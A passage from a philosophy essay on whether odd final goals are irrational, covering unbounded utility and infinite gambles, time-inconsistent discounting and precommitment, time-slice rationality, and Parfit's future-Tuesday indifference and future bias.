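The table continues forever. Helen prefers every replacement to the prize it replaces, so it seems she should prefer the new gamble. But the new gamble gives a 1/4 chance of 1 life (half of the first 1/2), a 1/8 chance of 3 lives, a 1/16 chance of 9 lives, and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance of nothing. These are the chances she started with, so she prefers the gamble to itself.

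The proof would fail if the table stopped at any row, because the last replacement would introduce a prize that the original gamble didn't contain. The proof therefore depends on the rule that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole, even when infinitely many parts are improved at once.

### McGee's bets and Satan's apple

The philosopher Vann McGee's 1999 argument against unbounded utility uses infinitely many bets. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) sets out the bets, which depend on when a fair coin first lands tails. Wins and losses are in units of utility, so for Helen they can be lives.

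| First tails on toss | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | +9 | −10 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −22 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +45 | −1 (bet 5 loses 46) |
| Expected value | +1.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.0625 | |

Every bet is worth taking by itself, but anyone who takes them all is certain to lose 1. (If the coin never lands tails, which has zero probability, bet 1 loses 1.) A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

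Arntzenius and colleagues reply with a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She does better to take any given piece than to refuse it, whatever she does about the others. But it would be absurd for her to take them all. So although every bet is worth adding, it doesn't follow that Helen should take them all. She can take the first million and stop, even though one more would have been better wherever she stopped.

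Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* compares pursuing a goal without an upper limit to being asked to name a whole number and receiving that many dollars, where a larger number would always have been better. It also argues that an upper limit on utility doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone who values nothing above $1 might be offered 50 cents today, 75 cents for waiting until tomorrow, 87.5 cents for waiting another day, and so on, and end up waiting forever.

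This seems a good answer to McGee, but it doesn't help with X and Y. With X and Y, Helen has only three plans: pay, listen and keep X, or listen and swap. Listening and keeping X is certain to turn out better than paying, and neither of the other plans is certain to turn out better than listening and keeping X.

Arntzenius and colleagues have another reply that would apply to her. They argue that a rational person who can't bind her later self may lose in ways she can foresee, and that this is her misfortune rather than a failure of rationality. Russell and Isaacs point out that this reply would equally excuse people who violate the finite version of the Sure Thing Principle.

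### Recklessness, timidity and the cost of a ceiling

Helen could avoid all of this by putting a ceiling on her utilities. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why that is also hard to accept. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 0.999 chance of 10 years, then for a 0.999² chance of 100 years, and so on. Each deal multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of 10^50,000 years, so you will almost certainly die that night.

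Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how good such gambles are must have one of three features:

- *Recklessness*: however good a sure payoff is, and however tiny a chance, the tiny chance of some finite but large enough payoff is better.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no finite increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight decrease in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: "better than" is not always transitive.

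If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always make the next deal better than the one before. If "better than" is also transitive, the last deal is better than the first. The devil can keep lowering the chance, so the theory is reckless.

Helen is reckless. She would give up a billion happy lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^22, because the expected number is ten times as large. If she also thinks that infinitely many happy lives would be better than any finite number, she must prefer any chance of infinitely many, however small, to a guarantee of any finite number. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants being nearly sure that an infinite payoff is impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they were reckless they would probably spend almost everything looking for the infinite payoff instead.

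With a ceiling, Helen would be timid. She need not stop preferring more lives to fewer. For example, she could give N lives a utility of N/(N + 10^10), which always rises with N but never reaches 1. The St Petersburg gamble then has an expected utility below 1, and some number of lives for certain is better. Now let her choose between two gambles on one coin toss. (Beckstead and Thomas have a similar case about years of happy life and an extra second of misery.)

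| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^20 lives | 2 lives | about 0.50000000005 |
| B | 10^80 lives | no lives | just under 0.5 |

Helen chooses A. She gives up a 50% chance of multiplying the number of happy lives by 10^60 for the sake of two lives if the coin lands tails. At 10^20 lives she is so close to the ceiling that all further lives add only about one ten-billionth to her utility, while the first two lives add twice that. With a different ceiling, the same problem would arise at different numbers.

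The ceiling also makes Helen's choices depend on places she can't affect. If distant galaxies already contain 10^20 happy lives, another billion here would add almost no value. Someone whose goal is to prevent suffering would need a floor, so that beyond some point further misery would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find that even less plausible.

McGee found it hard to believe that reason requires a ceiling. In a passage that Russell and Isaacs quote, he pointed out that a ceiling would require us to prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of utter happiness, if the happiness began late enough. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that rejecting recklessness across the board conflicts with three plausible principles: a minimal principle of dominance, the principle that preferences don't go in circles, and the principle that any outcome could be better or worse.

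### Limiting the axioms to finite cases

Helen's defenders can say that the axioms were never meant for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. If every gamble has finitely many outcomes, she satisfies all of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and none of the proofs against her apply. Some readers of Christiano's post suggested a weaker restriction, which allows some gambles with infinitely many outcomes but limits how they can be combined.

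Christiano replied that his own uncertainty about the world already seems to resemble the St Petersburg gamble, at least for the number of happy people. If so, Helen faces such a gamble whenever she considers how large the future might be, even if she refuses to bet on coin tosses. Another reader pointed out that physics may allow only finitely many outcomes. Helen might then avoid the problem in practice, but it would be strange if the consistency of her preferences depended on physics. Arntzenius and colleagues, who want to defend unbounded utility, call this kind of restriction a "craven line of retreat".

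A bolder defence is to accept infinite gambles but deny that dominance reasoning applies to them. Improving each of infinitely many parts would then not always improve the whole, just as taking every piece of apple doesn't improve Eve's situation. In a forum exchange on *Why I'm a fanatic*, one side says that Helen's disappointment with every result is due to strange mathematics rather than a fault in her view. The other replies that the usual arguments for the finite axioms also support the infinite ones.

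Russell and Isaacs argue for the same answer in detail. We accept the finite Sure Thing Principle largely because people who violate it choose plans that are certain to turn out worse than an available alternative, and give something up to avoid information. Helen does both, and the argument applies to her even though the question she avoids, like many questions, has infinitely many possible answers.

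One can also change the axioms. Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, but *Utility need not be bounded* proposes a weaker set that allows every preference ordering Savage's axioms allow, as well as some with unbounded utility.

A more recent proposal, *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes, to give the St Petersburg gamble an infinite expected value. A half chance of the gamble is worth half as much, and adding a life to the gamble raises its value by one. This requires giving up the continuity axiom. It lets Helen compare infinite gambles more finely, but it doesn't solve the problem with X and Y. An infinite expected value exceeds any finite number of lives by more than 100, so she will still want to swap whatever X yields, and will still give up 50 lives to avoid finding out what that is.

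### A formal rule that goes beyond consistency

The Countable Sure Thing Principle is formal in the sense that it does not mention what the gambles yield. An observer can tell that Helen violates it without knowing whether happy lives are worth having. The violation also does not depend on her changing her mind. Russell and Isaacs say that what matters is what she endorses doing, and even before she learns the result, she endorses swapping given each possible result but endorses not swapping overall.

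Helen's preferences don't contradict each other, though they seem to clash. If preferences are dispositions to choose, she can act on all of hers in one possible world by refusing to swap before the news and agreeing to swap after it. If they are beliefs about what is better, they can all be true unless "better than" obeys the infinite principle. That principle is much less secure than transitivity, which the case against Maurice's beliefs relied on. Russell and Isaacs argued for the principle but say they are not sure what to think. They still see nothing wrong with Methuselah, a character from Arntzenius and colleagues, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension of his life.

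The principle seems better described as a formal requirement stronger than consistency. Someone who accepts it has a reason to criticise Helen that doesn't depend on the value of happy lives, but Helen can reject the principle without contradicting herself.

Even if she accepts the principle, she may still want as many happy lives as possible, always preferring more to fewer. She only has to stop giving each life equal weight when she compares gambles. Russell and Isaacs show that the principle also permits some things to be infinitely better than others, and forbids only an endless series in which each prospect is at least twice as good as the last. Their example is Maggie, who satisfies the principle even though she prefers any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park.

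## Taking the smaller reward when it comes near

Helen will rank gambles next week the same way she does today, but Ivan's preferences are less steady. In 10 days, he will choose between £60 that day and £100 two days later. Today he prefers the £100, but when the day comes he takes the £60, although he has learned nothing new and needs the money no more than before. His preferences are time-inconsistent, which means that his ranking of the same dated options reverses merely because time has passed.

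People mostly want money as a means. To make this a case about final goals, let each pound stand for a fixed amount of pleasure that Ivan gets on the day of payment and wants for its own sake.

### Hyperbolic and exponential discounting

Ivan discounts rewards, giving each one less weight the longer he has to wait for it. Economists often explain reversals like his with a hyperbolic formula:

*V = A / (1 + kD)*

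V is the value Ivan now places on a reward, A is the reward's amount, D is the delay in days, and k sets how quickly that value falls with delay. Suppose his k is 1 per day.

| Day | Value of £60 on day 10 | Value of £100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/11 = 5.5 | 100/13 = 7.7 |
| 8 | 60/3 = 20 | 100/5 = 20 |
| 9 | 60/2 = 30 | 100/4 = 25 |
| 10 | 60/1 = 60 | 100/3 = 33.3 |

The extra wait for the £100 is always two days, but it raises the number Ivan divides by only slightly on day 0, from 11 to 13, and triples it on day 10, from 1 to 3.

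An exponential discounter multiplies a reward's value by the same number, d, for each day of delay, so that V = A × d^D. On any day up to day 10, the £100 is worth (100/60) × d² times as much to him as the £60. This ratio doesn't depend on how many days are left, so his preference can't reverse. If d is 0.9, the £100 is always worth 1.35 times as much, and he waits for it. If d is 0.7, it is always worth about 0.82 times as much, and he takes the £60, as he intended to from the start.

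### Strotz's result and a general condition

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has a fixed stock of a good to consume over several years, knows exactly what the future holds, and may revise his plan at any moment. Strotz found that if the weight this person gives a future pleasure depends on how far off it is, he will stick to his original plan only if he discounts at a constant rate (exponential discounting). The importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so he has no reason to change his plan.

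Strotz distinguished valuing a day for how near it is from valuing it for its date. He might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is near, or because it is his birthday. The weight he gives the day because it is his birthday stays the same as the day approaches, so it causes no reversal of preference.

A more general result, in which an agent may discount differently at different ages, comes from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is some number α such that

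*d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.*

In other words, the later weights must be the original weights multiplied by the same number, which leaves every ranking unchanged. Ivan fails this condition because on day 0 he gives day 10 about 1.2 times as much weight as day 12, but on day 10 he gives it three times as much.

Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. It can stop only once, for a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. At step 1 it plans to stop at step 2, but at step 2 it plans to stop at step 3 because the reward there is larger. It keeps changing its plan this way forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter who multiplies by 0.9 for each step would value the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.58, and would stop at step 3.

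### Three properties and an experiment

It is tempting to infer from Ivan's answers on a single day that he will change his mind. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that the inference needs an extra assumption, and distinguishes three properties:

- *Stationarity*: on any given day, the ranking of two payments depends on the amounts and the gap between the dates, and not on how far off both payments are.
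- *Time invariance*: the ranking depends on how long from now each payment will come, whatever today's date is. Halevy compares this to timing payments by a stopwatch instead of a calendar.
- *Time consistency*: the ranking of two payments on fixed dates is the same whenever one asks for it.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Ivan is time-invariant, since he would answer the same questions the same way on any date. But he isn't stationary, because he prefers £60 now to £100 in two days, but £100 in 12 days to £60 in 10. So he can't be time-consistent.

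Suppose a woman would rather have one glass of champagne on her birthday than two the day after, but on any other date would wait a day for the second glass. She isn't stationary either, but if she keeps these preferences all year, she is time-consistent, and nothing seems wrong with her. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

Halevy tested all three properties on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 immediately and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and the same range of amounts in five. Four weeks later they made the second set of choices again, when the $100 was available immediately. For each set, Halevy recorded the amount at which a student became willing to wait. A coin toss decided whether the earlier or the later choice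 would count, and the students also made similar choices for $10. In a second version, the gap was five weeks and the students did not know in advance what the later session would involve.

| Pattern in the $100 choices | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three properties | 41 | 22 |
| Time-consistent only | 15 | 3 |
| Stationary only | 25 | 12 |
| Time-invariant only | 12 | 6 |
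| None | 24 | 16 |

In the main experiment, 48% of the students were time-consistent, as were 42% in the second version. Ignoring differences of a dollar raises these figures to 60% and 56%. Only three students in the main experiment and five in the second version fitted Ivan's pattern, in which someone gives the same answers on both dates but is more patient about distant payments. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 37 became less patient as the payment approached, which is not significantly more than half.

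Some of these changes probably had little to do with final goals. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 every time in at least one of the two sessions, and only four of them gave the same answers in both. Halevy suggests that such students were short of cash. Running out of money could change a student's answers without changing what the student cares about.

### Binding a later self

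Ivan's response to his reversal depends on whether he predicts it. Suppose that on day 0 a bank offers, for a fee, to commit him to waiting for the £100. If he is naive, he expects to wait anyway, so he refuses to pay, and on day 10 he takes the £60. If he is sophisticated, he predicts that without the commitment he will take the £60 on day 10. That is worth 5.5 to him now, while £100 on day 12 is worth 7.7, so he will pay up to £2.24 for the commitment.

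On day 10 Ivan will want to be released from the lock, and would pay up to £26.67 of the £60 to get out. A bank that sold him the lock for £2 and the release for £26 would leave him with £32, when he could have had £60 by doing nothing. This is a money pump much like the one used on Maurice. It works only if Ivan does not foresee the second sale, because he would have no reason to buy a lock he expected to pay to open.

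Strotz calls binding oneself "precommitment". He begins his article with Odysseus, who asks to be tied up and tells his men to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. When precommitment is impossible, he recommends consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually carry out. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) illustrates the difference between naive and sophisticated planning with a smoker who can quit at some cost or never quit and die painfully. The naive smoker always plans to quit later and never does. The sophisticated smoker looks for a plan that none of her future selves will want to abandon.

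Such plans may not be unique. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's future selves as opponents in a game. If the agent that kept putting off its reward expects to wait at step 3, it will stop at step 2. Knowing this, it can safely wait at step 1. The resulting plan is to stop at even-numbered steps. A plan to stop at odd-numbered steps is equally consistent, but it gives a reward of 1/2 instead of 2/3. The agent at step 1 can pick the better plan, but in general different selves may prefer different plans. Lattimore and Hutter take this as another reason to avoid time-inconsistent discounting.

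### Whether attitudes at different times can clash

Ivan's preferences pass the tests in the earlier sections. They are complete and transitive on each day, and the joint satisfiability test applies only to attitudes he holds at the same time. If preferring something means believing it better, his belief on day 10 contradicts his belief on day 0, but this happens whenever someone changes their mind. Finding fault with Ivan requires a diachronic norm, a rule about how attitudes at different times should fit together.

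Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who is at odds with himself over time, as long as he takes the conflict into account. He wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and compared such a person to a family of brothers who share an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide the income, knowing that he will die and the next brother will take over.

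The philosophers Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have developed this thought into a theory. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that the attitudes you ought to have at a given time do not depend directly on your attitudes at other times. He also argues that you should treat your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes the same way you treat your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

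One of Hedden's arguments uses an imagined case about personal identity, in which a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds one exact copy of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original woman. Hedden thinks we can know what the copies ought to believe without settling this, because it depends only on the evidence each of them has. A norm that tied a person's beliefs to her own earlier beliefs would make what each copy ought to believe depend on whether she is the original woman. His other argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind.

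One objection is that wild changes of mind look irrational. Hedden describes a physicist who favours four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day, without any new evidence. Hedden agrees that the physicist is at fault, but blames particular beliefs, since the same evidence can't support all four.

That answer works for beliefs, the subject of Hedden's paper, but it is much harder to give for final goals. Suppose that at breakfast a man's only final goal is to breed roses, and by lunchtime it is to collect stamps. To say that one of these goals must be mistaken, a critic would need something that plays the role evidence plays for beliefs. The natural candidate is a view about what is worth wanting, but a defender of the coherence-only standard can't appeal to one. So if rationality only concerns a person's state at a single time, and consistency is the only test of final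 goals, the man's goals can change every hour without his being irrational.

Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why such changes still look bad. In Doody's example, you are on a game show with two boxes, one containing a skiing holiday and the other a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in that box. Then you think about the slopes, come to prefer skiing, and take the skiing box instead. You could have had skiing and the $50, which you would have preferred. Yet each choice was reasonable when you made it, provided that when you placed the voucher, you thought it at least as likely as not that you would still prefer the beach.

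Doody compares this with a show in which you don't know which box holds which holiday, so you put the voucher in the box that is more likely, on the roll of a die, to hold your favourite. If the roll goes against you, you also end up without the $50, but nobody calls you irrational. Doody explains the difference by saying that people want to be able to tell a flattering story about themselves. In the first show you could have hidden your change of heart by taking the box with the voucher, but you didn't, whereas in the second you had no way to hide your bad luck. If this is right, your fault in the first show is that you failed to serve a desire you have now. Someone who really didn't care how his life looked would not be at fault, though Doody thinks we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about such people.

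Others think Hedden's view leaves out part of what pursuing a goal involves. A review of his book *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a bachelor's degree, which requires a student to choose a subject and stay committed to it. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm across time, that people should fill in the details of their partial plans. Podgorski (2016) defends such norms for mental processes like reasoning, which take time. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that any norms of this kind derive from more basic norms about single times.

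Even if the critics are right, it is unclear whether Ivan has done anything wrong. A norm about filling in plans requires a student to choose her courses while she still wants the degree, but not to keep wanting it.

### A constant goal about now

Perhaps Ivan's goal never changed. Every day of his life, he wants pleasure, and wants it more the closer it is to now. Only the day that "now" refers to changes. This fits Halevy's definitions, under which someone with a constant goal of this kind is time-invariant.

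Goals that refer to the person who has them work the same way. Parfit's two mothers each want the best for "my child", and they disagree about who should get the apples because the phrase refers to a different child for each of them. Neither mother's goal is inconsistent. Ivan on day 0 and Ivan on day 10 are in a similar position, except that the later Ivan always acts last. Similarly, the agent that kept putting off its reward follows its goal at every step, yet stopping at step 2 would have been better by its standards at both step 1 and step 2.

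Galperti and Strulovici (2013) go further in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*. They argue that a person who looks ahead in a logically consistent way must care about her overall well-being in all future periods, not just her momentary pleasure, and that this makes her time-inconsistent. For example, suppose a woman's well-being on any day is her pleasure that day, plus 0.4 times her well-being the next day, plus 0.2 times her well-being the day after that.

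1. Today, a unit of pleasure tomorrow counts for 0.4.
2. A unit the day after tomorrow counts for 0.2 directly. It also counts for 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through its effect on tomorrow's well-being, which makes 0.36 in all.
3. So today she prefers 15 units the day after tomorrow, worth 5.4, to 10 units tomorrow, worth 4.
4. When tomorrow comes, the 10 units are worth 10 and the 15 units are worth 6, so she takes the 10.

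If she cared directly only about her well-being on the next day, she would discount exponentially and never reverse her preference. But caring directly about the day after that as well does not seem inconsistent.

### When final goals simply change

A constant goal about the present can explain Ivan's choices, but not everyone's. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician and valued the emotional side of life. Then she stopped caring about either and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics.

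The strictest diachronic norm would forbid any change in final preferences. Hedden rejects this norm in a book that Lenman reviews in *Reasons without Humans*, and few people would want to defend it, since anyone who outgrew a wish to drive trains would violate it. A wide-scope version would ban only the combination of Blandine's wanting a life in music at twenty and not wanting one at thirty. But at thirty she can no longer change what she wanted at twenty, so she can comply only by wanting music again. A norm against changing goals without good reason would be more plausible, but it would require an account of which reasons for wanting physics are good.

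On Hedden's approach, Blandine may simply study physics. Her earlier goal has no more authority over her than a stranger's would.

She could also say that her goal was always to do whatever she cared about most at the time. That goal is constant, but anyone could claim to have it, however often their goals changed, just as any traveller with circular preferences could use Maurice's defence. She probably didn't have that goal anyway. Suppose someone had offered her a pill when she was twenty that would make her care only about something easy, such as folding napkins. If all she wanted was to do whatever she cared about, she would have had no objection, but a young musician would surely refuse the pill.

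In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He would like to sign now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Signing would serve his current goal, and trying to get out of the agreement later would serve the goal he has then, so neither involves conflicting goals at a single time. Pettigrew proposes that people in such cases should choose by a weighted average of their past, present and future values. Much of his book is about how to set the weights, which requirements of consistency at a single time cannot determine.

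### Goals that never reverse

Suppose, though, that rationality does require time consistency. Jack discounts exponentially, with his concern for the future halving every hour, so he never reverses a preference when he reconsiders it. Yet he would rather have £1 now than £16 million in 24 hours, because 24 halvings divide the later sum by about 16.8 million.

Karen cares equally about every day up to the end of 2030 and not about anything after it. She meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition too, because the weight she gives to each date never changes. Someone indifferent to particular days of the week can meet it in the same way. On the last evening of 2030, Karen would accept fifty years of misery, starting the next morning, in exchange for a biscuit. She has always known she would make this trade, and she doesn't want to commit herself in advance to refusing it.

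Laura always cares equally about the next forty years and not at all about what comes later. Unlike Jack and Karen, she is inconsistent, though most people would think her much more sensible than either of them. Today she prefers a small pleasure in 39 years to a great one in 41. Two years from now she will prefer the great one, because it will have come within her forty years.

Ivan could become consistent by learning to wait for the £100, or by becoming so impatient that he wanted the £60 from the start.

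## Not caring about pain on future Tuesdays

Karen's concern for her future stops for good at the end of 2030, but Parfit imagines a hedonist whose concern has a gap every week. This man, who could be called Martin, cares greatly and equally about the pleasures and pains in every part of his future, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonizing operation next Tuesday than a slightly painful one next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

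Martin has no false beliefs that could explain this. He knows that the operation will hurt far more on Tuesday, and that he is the one it will hurt. He also knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. (Bostrom borrows the case in arguing for the orthogonality thesis, as *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* mentions.)

### Why Parfit thinks Martin is irrational

Hume would not have considered Martin's preference contrary to reason. Parfit answers that Hume thought only about reasons for believing things, and that there are also reasons for acting. By "irrational" Parfit means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. A desire is open to such criticism if its object is in no respect worth wanting. Martin can explain why he prefers the agony only by saying that it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks that this is no reason, and that it is irrational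 to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

Parfit is otherwise tolerant of odd desires. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, and he thinks neither attitude is irrational. He approves of the whim, suggested by Thomas Nagel, of wanting parsley on the moon. A person can even have good grounds for choosing the worse of two pains, for instance as a penance or to toughen himself, but Martin has no such purpose.

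Parfit compares Martin with two other imaginary people. One cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later, so he would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now. The other gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home but won't help those a mile and a quarter away. Many people care more about the near future, or about their neighbours, and Parfit is less sure that they are irrational. He objects that the imaginary people's concern depends on a "purely positional" property and draws an arbitrary line.

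This complaint doesn't accuse Martin of contradicting himself. There is a possible world in which he gets the operation he prefers, so he passes the joint satisfiability test. If preferring something means believing it better, he believes that agony on Tuesday is better than slight pain on Wednesday, which may be false but isn't contradictory. He would be inconsistent if he also agreed with Parfit that the day makes no difference to how bad a pain is, but he could become consistent again by giving up that belief.

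Parfit later used future agony to attack subjectivism, the view that all our reasons for acting depend on what we want. Shemmer (2020) explains the difficulty in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. Most subjectivists hold that only present desires can give a person reasons. On Monday, Martin has no desire that Tuesday's agony would frustrate, so these subjectivists must say he has no reason to avoid it, while Parfit thinks he obviously has one.

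### Street's defence and the experience machine

Sharon Street is a subjectivist who accepts that Martin may have no such reason. Her *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that he seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that she considers two ways of imagining him.

Suppose first that Martin's indifference lapses every Tuesday, as Parfit's description suggests. On Monday he arranges the agony, and at midnight he starts to regret it. If he foresees this, he might pay a nurse on Monday to lock him in. His preferences are then time-inconsistent, like Ivan's, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. We may dislike what he does on Monday because it seems cruel to the person who will wake up on Tuesday. That is a moral objection, and it doesn't show that his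 preference on Monday was irrational.

Suppose the indifference lasts through Tuesday. Street calls this version of the man Indy. Indy feels the pain but stays calm, rather like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. He may not suffer in the ordinary way at all. If he doesn't, it is sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell thinks it is too sensible. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. So Indy may simply prefer pains that don't make him suffer, as most people do. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, Chappell imagines a man whose psychology is the same every day and whose preference depends on his concept of Tuesday. If this man wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, pain on a Tuesday is as agonising for him as on any other day. Chappell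 would offer him, and Indy, a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience:

- on Tuesday, intense suffering, if necessary after the machine has convinced him that it is Wednesday
- on Wednesday, moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and only seemed not to because he doesn't normally suffer then. Chappell says that if Indy chooses Tuesday, he was never as reasonable as he seemed.

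Street could let Indy choose Wednesday, but he would then no longer be an example of the attitude she is defending. She would do better to defend the man who chooses Tuesday. According to Shemmer, Street thinks people find indifference to future agony irrational because nearly everyone cares about their own future agony and generalises too far from that. She could add that this man is consistent, because his view of what matters is the same on Monday as on Tuesday. In the machine he will beg for the pain to stop, but only because he thinks it is Wednesday. If someone told him it was Tuesday, he would stop minding.

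This reply shows that the man is consistent, which is all that the coherence-only standard requires. But Indy was sympathetic because he didn't suffer and so seemed sane, whereas this man suffers terribly and could have avoided it.

### Finding a reason for Martin in his own desires

Other subjectivists agree with Parfit that Martin has a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony, and try to explain that reason without saying that anything is objectively worth wanting. David Sobel proposes that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. He also thinks that being in agony involves wanting it to stop. So on Tuesday Martin will have a reason to escape the pain, which gives him a reason on Monday to choose Wednesday. On this principle, choosing Tuesday in Chappell's machine is also a mistake, since the man in it will want the pain to stop. Indy makes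 no such mistake, because a pain he doesn't mind isn't agony.

Shemmer objects that Sobel assumes a future concern counts now because it will be Martin's, which Martin would deny. My birthday in ten years will be mine, but that doesn't mean I should celebrate it today. It is also unclear how much weight a future reason should have. Shemmer imagines a man who expects to lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money. It is hard to believe that he must start working towards that fortune now if such a life doesn't appeal to him.

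Shemmer's own view is that all reasons depend on present desires, but that people can be justified in treating some of their future reasons as if they already had authority. Suppose you have a policy of drinking no more than two glasses of wine when you are out with friends. It is usually wise not to reconsider the policy at the table. But if the conversation turns to drinking policies and you think the matter through, you should do whatever your present desires support, even if that means breaking the policy. Shemmer thinks that some policies about the future deserve more protection, like a constitution that ordinary laws cannot override. Certain desires then don't count as grounds for breaking or repealing the policy, even while you are reconsidering it. Shemmer justifies this protection on the grounds that people are often mistaken about what they really care about.

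Such a policy could help a young climber in Shemmer's paper, who takes risks on cliffs and says he couldn't care less about ending up in a wheelchair, because he may care more than he thinks. But Parfit stipulates that Martin really is indifferent, so Martin may have no hidden concern for a policy to protect. Shemmer can accept this, because he thinks future agony gives present reasons to some people but not others.

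In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Michael Smith tries to show that even Martin would want to avoid the agony if he were fully coherent. Smith starts from a rational agent's abilities to form beliefs for good reasons and to satisfy desires.

1. These abilities can conflict. In wishful thinking, for example, a person's desire that something be true interferes with his judgment of the evidence.
2. To bring them fully into harmony, an agent needs a dominant desire not to interfere with the exercise of either ability, now or in the future.
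3. Agony prevents people from exercising these abilities.
4. So a fully coherent agent wants to avoid future agony.

Smith does not discuss Tuesdays, but the conclusion makes no exception for them. If the argument worked, it would be a success for the coherence-only standard, because it would derive a particular desire from structure alone. But the second step seems too strong. Martin could avoid wishful thinking on Monday by wanting to follow the evidence on Monday, and it isn't obvious why he must also care how well he will reason on Tuesday. It is also strange to object to agony because it stops people from reasoning. A general anaesthetic does that too, so in this respect an hour of unconsciousness would be as bad as an hour of agony. And if a severe pain left Martin's mind clear, the argument would give him no reason to avoid it.

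### Preferring a longer pain in the past

Nobody has Martin's attitude to Tuesdays, but most people have another attitude to time that is hard to justify. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he has come for a safe but very painful operation without anaesthetic. The staff give patients a drug afterwards that makes them forget the operation. His nurse can't remember which of two patients he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would much rather have had the ten-hour operation, although his life would then contain nine more hours of pain.

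In a second version of the case, Parfit remembers being in pain yesterday, but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and it is over, or he had two hours and has another hour to come. He still hopes it was five hours, so his preference doesn't depend on having forgotten the pain.

A prisoner who knows that he will be tortured this afternoon, and can't prevent it, doesn't feel as if it were already over. So people don't care less about past pain merely because they can do nothing about it. Parfit uses these cases against philosophers who say that the mere timing of a pain cannot matter. If they were right, it would be irrational to be relieved that an ordeal is over.

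This preference, known as future bias, is unstable. While both operations lie ahead, a patient would choose one hour of pain over ten, but once the ten hours are past, he prefers them to one hour still to come. Tom Dougherty argued in 2011 that people with future bias can be exploited if they are also averse to risk, even though nobody can move a pain into the past. *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) summarizes that argument and discusses Victoria, who cares as much about five hours of past pain as about one hour of future pain.

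Suppose Victoria will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a one-hour operation on Thursday, with equal chances. She won't know which until the end of the week, and if she has the operation on Tuesday, she will forget it. She dislikes risk, so she will accept a slightly unfair bet that pays her if things go badly and costs her if they go well. An insurer offers her one bet on Monday and another on Wednesday.

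| | Four hours on Tuesday | One hour on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's bet | gains £99 | loses £101 |
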